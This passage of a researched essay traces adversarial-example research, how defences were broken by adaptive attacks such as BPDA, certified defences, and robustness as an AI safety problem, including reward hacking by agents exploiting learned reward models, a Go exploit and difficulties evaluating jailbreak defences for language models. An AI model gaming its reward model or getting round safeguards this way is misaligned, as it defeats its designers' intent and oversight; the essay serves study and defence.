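The other defences in that study did much worse. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers claimed that all nine resisted attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. For some of the defences, the table compares the accuracy under attack that the developers reported with the accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured.

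| Defence | What spoiled the gradient | Reported | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Rounding of pixel values | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Rounding of pixel values | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (strongest version) | Random, non-smooth filters | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A very long chain of calculations | 46% | 9% |

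Goodfellow helped develop thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A brightness of 0.69 gives the same row, so small changes like this have no effect and the slope is zero. He and his colleagues meant to break up the near-linear behaviour that he blamed for adversarial examples. In their own tests, however, the direct attack left accuracy at 80% while examples transferred from another model cut it to 67%, a warning that the encoding might be hiding the gradient.

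Athalye and colleagues recovered the gradient with a method they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, but replaces the step that hides the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For example, if a filter returns almost the same image it receives, the attacker can treat it as making no change. The approximation serves the same purpose as the substitute model in OpenAI's argument, but the attacker only has to approximate one part of the model. Against defences that use randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, a method Athalye had developed in 2017 to make a picture adversarial from many viewpoints.

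Combining defences could make a network less robust. An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding kept only 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for Madry and colleagues' network without it. The encoded network had been trained against a weak attack and was not robust to a stronger one.

### Defences tested by their own designers

Defenders began testing their own defences against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack around it. The share of new defences tested this way by their designers rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But the tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented all of them. Most gave no more protection than a baseline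 model.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masked the gradient on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image changes which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations around the image, then reduced accuracy to 0.16% with a 100-step attack that followed the averaged gradients.

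The designers had tested k-Winners-Take-All with examples transferred from a separately trained copy, believing this to be the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues replied that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time and tend to need larger perturbations than direct ones. OpenAI had called using such a substitute model a "very good strategy" for the attacker. It exposes many models that hide their gradients, but a defence that survives it may still fail against an attacker who queries the model directly.

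One defence had a final step that computed log(exp(y)), which is just y. The step only made the gradient numerically unstable, and removing it broke the defence. Another was so random that it misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. OpenAI's complaint that defences leave an opening for an attacker who knows about them had held up well, even though defenders were now looking for the opening themselves.

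### Defences with proofs

All of these results depend on somebody finding an attack. Researchers have since developed certified defences, which come with the kind of proof that OpenAI had considered very difficult to give, though only for limited sets of perturbations. Two of the defences at the 2018 conference already came with provable claims, so Athalye and colleagues left them out of their study.

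One way to get a proof is to follow ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 2a − b from two pixels with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and ε = 0.1. Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, so the unit's output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The defender does this for every unit and passes the ranges on to the next layer. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no perturbation within ε can change the answer. The proof doesn't require finding the best attack, which OpenAI considered intractable.

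But the ranges are usually too wide, because the worst cases for different units may require the same pixel to be both bright and dark. The excess grows from layer to layer, so the defender has to train the network to keep the ranges narrow, which lowers its accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists a five-layer network from 2020 trained for verification. It classifies 44.73% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and is provably right on 32.24% under any attack within ε = 8/255. Its accuracy under the leaderboard's standard attacks is 32.64%, only 0.4 points above the proven figure.

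Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, works with larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the network chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label has probability p₁ and no other label exceeds p₂, the answer cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

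Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.32. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number by about one and a half brightness levels. The defender has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

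Certified defences only partly resolve OpenAI's doubt. Each certificate covers one image and changes to it up to a fixed size. It does not cover stickers on a stop sign or an unaltered photograph chosen to confuse the model.

### Robust accuracy by 2026

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, an ordinary network correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered images and none of the attacked ones. Madry and colleagues' model reaches 44.04% under attack. The top-ranked model, published in 2024, reaches 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. Its designers used 300 million synthetic images in training, whereas CIFAR-10 supplies 50,000 training images.

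Much of the improvement came early. The best entry from 2019 scored 59.53% and the best from 2020 scored 65.87%, while the next four years added only about eight points. The leaderboard's newest entries are from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still ranks the same model first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the top score as 75.28%, but that figure is for a model called MeanSparse, and RobustBench lowered its accuracy to 73.10% after an attack using BPDA.

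AutoAttack also misses some weaknesses. RobustBench lists a k-Winners-Take-All model at 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but that fell to 7.40% when the testers ran two of AutoAttack's component attacks more thoroughly. The leaderboard's figures are therefore upper limits on the models' accuracy against a determined attacker.

Results are worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top model on RobustBench classifies 42.66% of attacked images correctly and 75.22% of ordinary ones. On ImageNet, where the leaderboard halves the permitted change to 4/255, Bunzel found that 30 defended models averaged 46.69% accuracy under attack. The defended models were also less accurate on ordinary images than undefended networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Across all of Bunzel's tests, about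 half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small perturbations, which they called "largely unsolved to this day." The CIFAR-10 results support them, since even on small pictures with only ten labels, changes of at most eight brightness levels still make the leaderboard's best model wrong more than a quarter of the time.

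## Robustness as an AI safety problem

OpenAI's post suggested that studying adversarial examples might help researchers learn how to make AI systems safe. This is a reason to study them even when the immediate error, such as a wrong label on a small photograph, does little harm.

### The argument in the post

OpenAI wrote that people who think about AI safety usually think about one of its hardest questions: how to ensure that reinforcement-learning agents far more intelligent than humans behave as their designers intended. Adversarial examples show that even simple algorithms "can already behave in surprising ways that we do not intend". OpenAI therefore called them a concrete safety problem that researchers could address in the short term but that was hard enough to need a serious effort.

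The post describes both problems as a gap between what designers intend and what their systems do. That description fits both, but closing the gap in an image classifier may not help close it in a superhuman agent, and the post gives no reason to expect that it would. The causes also differ, since an outsider makes the classifier err by choosing its input, while the usual worry about advanced agents is that they will go wrong without an attacker.

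OpenAI's phrase "a concrete problem in AI safety" resembles the title of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published eight months earlier, in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thanked Goodfellow for helpful discussions. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It illustrates five problems with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might cause side effects, such as breaking a vase, or "hack" its reward by closing its eyes so that it sees no mess. It might also behave badly where humans can't check its work often enough, do something dangerous while exploring, or fail in surroundings unlike those it trained in. Adversarial examples are not among the five, but deliberate attacks come up near the end, under "Security", in a list of related topics that also includes privacy and fairness.

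Adversarial examples do appear in the discussion of reward hacking. Designers can't write a formula for "a clean office", so they may train a neural network to judge how clean the office looks and reward a cleaning robot accordingly. Amodei and colleagues warned that such a network could be vulnerable to "adversarial counterexamples".

Suppose the network scores a million possible camera images from 0 for filthy to 10 for spotless. It gets every score right except for one blurred picture of a filthy floor, which it scores 100. Its average error is only 0.0001 points, and a test on randomly chosen images would almost certainly miss the mistake. But a robot that looks for the highest possible score will try to produce the blurred picture, even without an attacker.

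OpenAI's post did not make this connection. Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training as one possible remedy, but cautioned that adversarial counterexamples are only one form of reward hacking.

### Goodfellow's stronger claim

In *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, a December talk at a workshop on alignment, Goodfellow (2017) made a much stronger claim than the post had. He defined alignment as "learning and respecting human preferences" and said that anyone who wanted to use it to guarantee safety would probably need to solve adversarial robustness first.

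Goodfellow argued that researchers had been working on alignment for decades under other names. Object recognition, for instance, means learning how people prefer to categorise images. An attacker who alters a picture until a classifier labels it an airplane with high confidence is maximising the classifier's estimate of a human preference, and the result need not look like an airplane to any human. An agent that maximises a learned reward can exploit errors in the reward model in the same way. Training agents on human feedback had made them more capable, but Goodfellow questioned whether it made them robust.

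Goodfellow also considered a less ambitious approach, in which a system imitates things that people have liked before instead of searching for whatever they would like most. Image generators, which do something similar, produced more natural pictures than adversarial attacks do, but one had learned to add floating symbols to its pictures of cats. He did not consider this approach a satisfactory safety mechanism either.

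Other safety proposals have an agent act cautiously, or defer to a human, when its confidence is low. Adversarial examples undermine these proposals too, because a model is often more confident about them than about ordinary inputs, as GoogLeNet was about the altered panda image.

Goodfellow chose the word "if" deliberately, to avoid implying that alignment was the only or the best route to safety. People disagree about values, some have bad ones, and people can cooperate without sharing all their values. It might be easier to build in a simpler principle, such as having little impact on the world or taking only reversible actions.

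Goodfellow's comparison between a reward maximiser and an attacker is persuasive, but the two don't have the same options. An attacker using FGSM can change each pixel of an existing picture separately, by up to ε, while a robot can produce only the images that its actions bring about, though these may look nothing like the training pictures. Goodfellow recognised this, and told the workshop that small, bounded perturbations were "not the real problem" and that alignment researchers should study the inputs that reward maximisers will visit. This weakens the link between his claim and most of the defences that researchers were then developing. One of the two promising techniques he presented was thermometer encoding, which Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018.

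### Signs of influence

There is little evidence that the post changed how people thought about AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, gave it one line in a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute reposted. Clark, who co-wrote the post, described it in *Issue 30* of his newsletter Import AI in two sentences that mention attack and defence but not safety. The link on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI safety, drew no comments. The idea that adversarial examples are a safety problem also predates the post. In the previous issue of Import AI, Clark had listed protecting machines against adversarial examples among the problems that safety researchers were working on.

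Within a few years, robustness was a standard category in AI safety. A 2019 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, divided AI safety into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) credits this division to a 2018 work by Ortega and Maini. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues listed four unsolved safety problems in 2022, one of which was making AI resilient to adversaries and unfamiliar situations.

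Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counted 14 papers on adversarial examples among the 35 that the workshop accepted, and only five on long-term safety. A panel there linked the two subjects much as Goodfellow had, describing reward gaming as a system finding adversarial examples for its own reward function. The panel also heard a warning that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough for long-term ones. Goodfellow's invited talk at the workshop is clear evidence of his influence on the field, but these sources don't show how much of that influence came through the 2017 post.

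The post's clearest influence is its definition of an adversarial example, which *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) quoted and adopted. Goodfellow co-wrote both the post and the paper.

The EU's AI Act uses wording similar to OpenAI's. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls "adversarial examples", among other names (European Commission, *Article 15*). OpenAI's definition differs mainly in adding that an attacker designed the input intentionally. The close resemblance doesn't show that the Act's drafters used the post, because Goodfellow and Papernot had published nearly the same definition on their own blog, and Gilmer and colleagues had repeated it by 2018.

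The Act also classifies adversarial examples differently than the safety researchers do. Article 15 covers them in its paragraph on cybersecurity, together with attacks on training data, while its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for both kinds of problem, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) traces unintended changes in a model's output to both adversarial and non-adversarial causes.

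Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, changed the timetable. The requirements were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

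### Who would attack this way?

OpenAI had called adversarial examples "a good aspect of security to work on". Gilmer and colleagues questioned this security rationale. They counted well over fifty recent papers on defences that assumed the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system whose attackers would be limited to changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example.

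Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can add an odd border to the picture to get past a copyright filter, since viewers won't mind. A spammer can write a message from scratch as long as it carries the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show it anything.

They also criticised the stop sign, the post's best-known example. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway. A classifier that resisted tiny perturbations but misread ordinary signs more often might be worse overall.

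Gilmer and colleagues generalised this point with the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model makes a mistake. Many defences made a model less accurate on ordinary pictures, and so more vulnerable to this attack. Robustness to small perturbations also did not carry over to large ones. Madry and colleagues' MNIST model, then the best defence against small perturbations on that dataset, got every digit wrong when an attacker could repaint the background freely. Drawing a random line across the image fooled it after a median of six attempts.

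Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on part of this, and the paper includes his reply. He argued that the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and reuse them. FGSM produces one altered version of each picture, a negligible share of all possible images, yet most undefended models get it wrong.

He thought that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers turn up. If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by a points and raises accuracy under attack by b points, it pays off when the share of inputs that come from attackers exceeds

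a / (a + b)

One defence that Goodfellow had helped develop improved overall accuracy only if more than 7.1% of inputs were adversarial. Compared with an undefended network, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is 1.10 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images and 73.71 points more accurate under attack, so by the same formula it improves overall accuracy once about 1.5% of inputs are adversarial. The trade-off has improved by this measure, but the calculation assumes that attackers keep to small perturbations, an assumption that Gilmer and colleagues found unrealistic.

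Their criticism applies to small perturbations as a security problem. It weakens the safety argument much less, because that argument doesn't depend on a human attacker. They even described adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues had named the same law as a source of reward hacking.

### Will more capable systems be robust?

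Robustness would need little special attention if AI systems gained it automatically as they became more capable. A network that understood images as well as people do might make no more mistakes under attack than they would.

The research non-profit FAR.AI disputed this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), citing its own experiments with Go. Its researchers trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The new program won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. The same exploit worked on the Go programs ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, and a group at DeepMind separately exploited a replica of AlphaZero.

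FAR.AI had chosen Go because it expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. A Go program trains against an opponent that is trying to beat it, so the training is meant to make it resist adversaries. KataGo also searches many moves ahead, which should expose some of its neural network's mistakes. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked when it examined 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs for superhuman play.

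The Go results show that a system can be superhuman on average and still lose almost every time to an opponent trained to exploit it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had made a similar observation about classifiers, calling robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". But Go is one narrow game, and FAR.AI conceded that greater capability often improves robustness. Pre-training, for example, makes image classifiers harder to fool. KataGo also struggles with positions that require careful counting, so its defeats might reflect gaps in competence that a more general system would not have.

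FAR.AI was mainly concerned about safety methods that use one AI system to train or check another. If a reward model has exploitable errors, training pushes the main system to find them. FAR.AI rated this risk as high for systems trained on a learned reward and low to medium for systems that only imitate human examples, which have little incentive to exploit errors. It gave a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would be. It acknowledged that these estimates were subjective, and it counted robustness as solved even if attackers could still cause limited losses, as long as they couldn't cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI preferred to look for alignment methods that would work even if their components could be fooled.

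### A warning to alignment researchers

Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break many of the image defences, gave alignment researchers similar advice in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. He urged his audience to choose problems that didn't also require solving adversarial examples.

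Carlini described a recent defence from a leading security conference. The model was 92% accurate on ordinary images, and its designers' own attack made it more accurate, which should have alarmed them. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. Researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about any other problem in the field, yet this published defence failed one of the simplest possible checks.

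Carlini valued attacks because they help estimate the worst case, not because he thought anyone would profit from making a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole. If a determined adversary can't make a model deceive its user, the model is unlikely to do so by chance. But a model that fails under attack may still behave well for years in ordinary use. The field's record is therefore good evidence that guarantees are hard to get, but weaker evidence about how often systems will fail without an attacker.

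### Language models

Carlini expected alignment researchers to have a harder time than his own field had, because they were working with language models. Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, explain why in detail. The version of their paper published at a 2026 conference is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which is blunter than the original title. In the text, they are more cautious and warn only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress." Their position paper argues from case studies and earlier results and reports no new measurements.

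An attack on an image classifier is easy to define as a change to the image, within a fixed limit, that alters the label. Without the limit, replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would count as an attack. Developers of language models want to prevent harmful answers to any input, so there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write. There is also no formal definition of a harmful answer. If a user asks a model to repeat an offensive sentence and it does, few people would call that a new vulnerability, but it is hard to write a rule that excludes such cases.

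Defenders of image classifiers can test them with a strong automatic attack, because pixel values vary continuously and the attack can follow the gradient. Gradients are much less useful for text, which consists of separate words and symbols. Attackers can still bypass language models' safeguards, but human experts do so more effectively than automatic methods. A defender therefore has no equivalent of PGD to train against or AutoAttack to test with. In his talk, Carlini acknowledged that text might be easier to defend, because it gives an attacker far fewer possibilities than a million pixel values do. But he could check an image defence in two days, and he doubted anyone knew how to check a defence for a language model.

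Scoring the results is also difficult. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count an attack as successful whenever the model doesn't refuse, even if its answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers in the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while letting through every harmful answer the judge misses. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe by this test, so researchers also have to measure whether a model is still useful. Companies update many leading models without announcing it, so two groups testing the same product may be testing different systems.

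More encouragingly, OpenAI researchers reported in January 2025 that giving the o1-preview and o1-mini models more time to reason made them more robust to a variety of attacks, without any adversarial training. In many cases the attackers' success rate fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. This supports the view that some robustness comes with capability. But the success rates are only for the attacks the researchers tried. Image defences have often failed against attacks designed specifically for them, so it is too early to know how well these models would resist such attacks.
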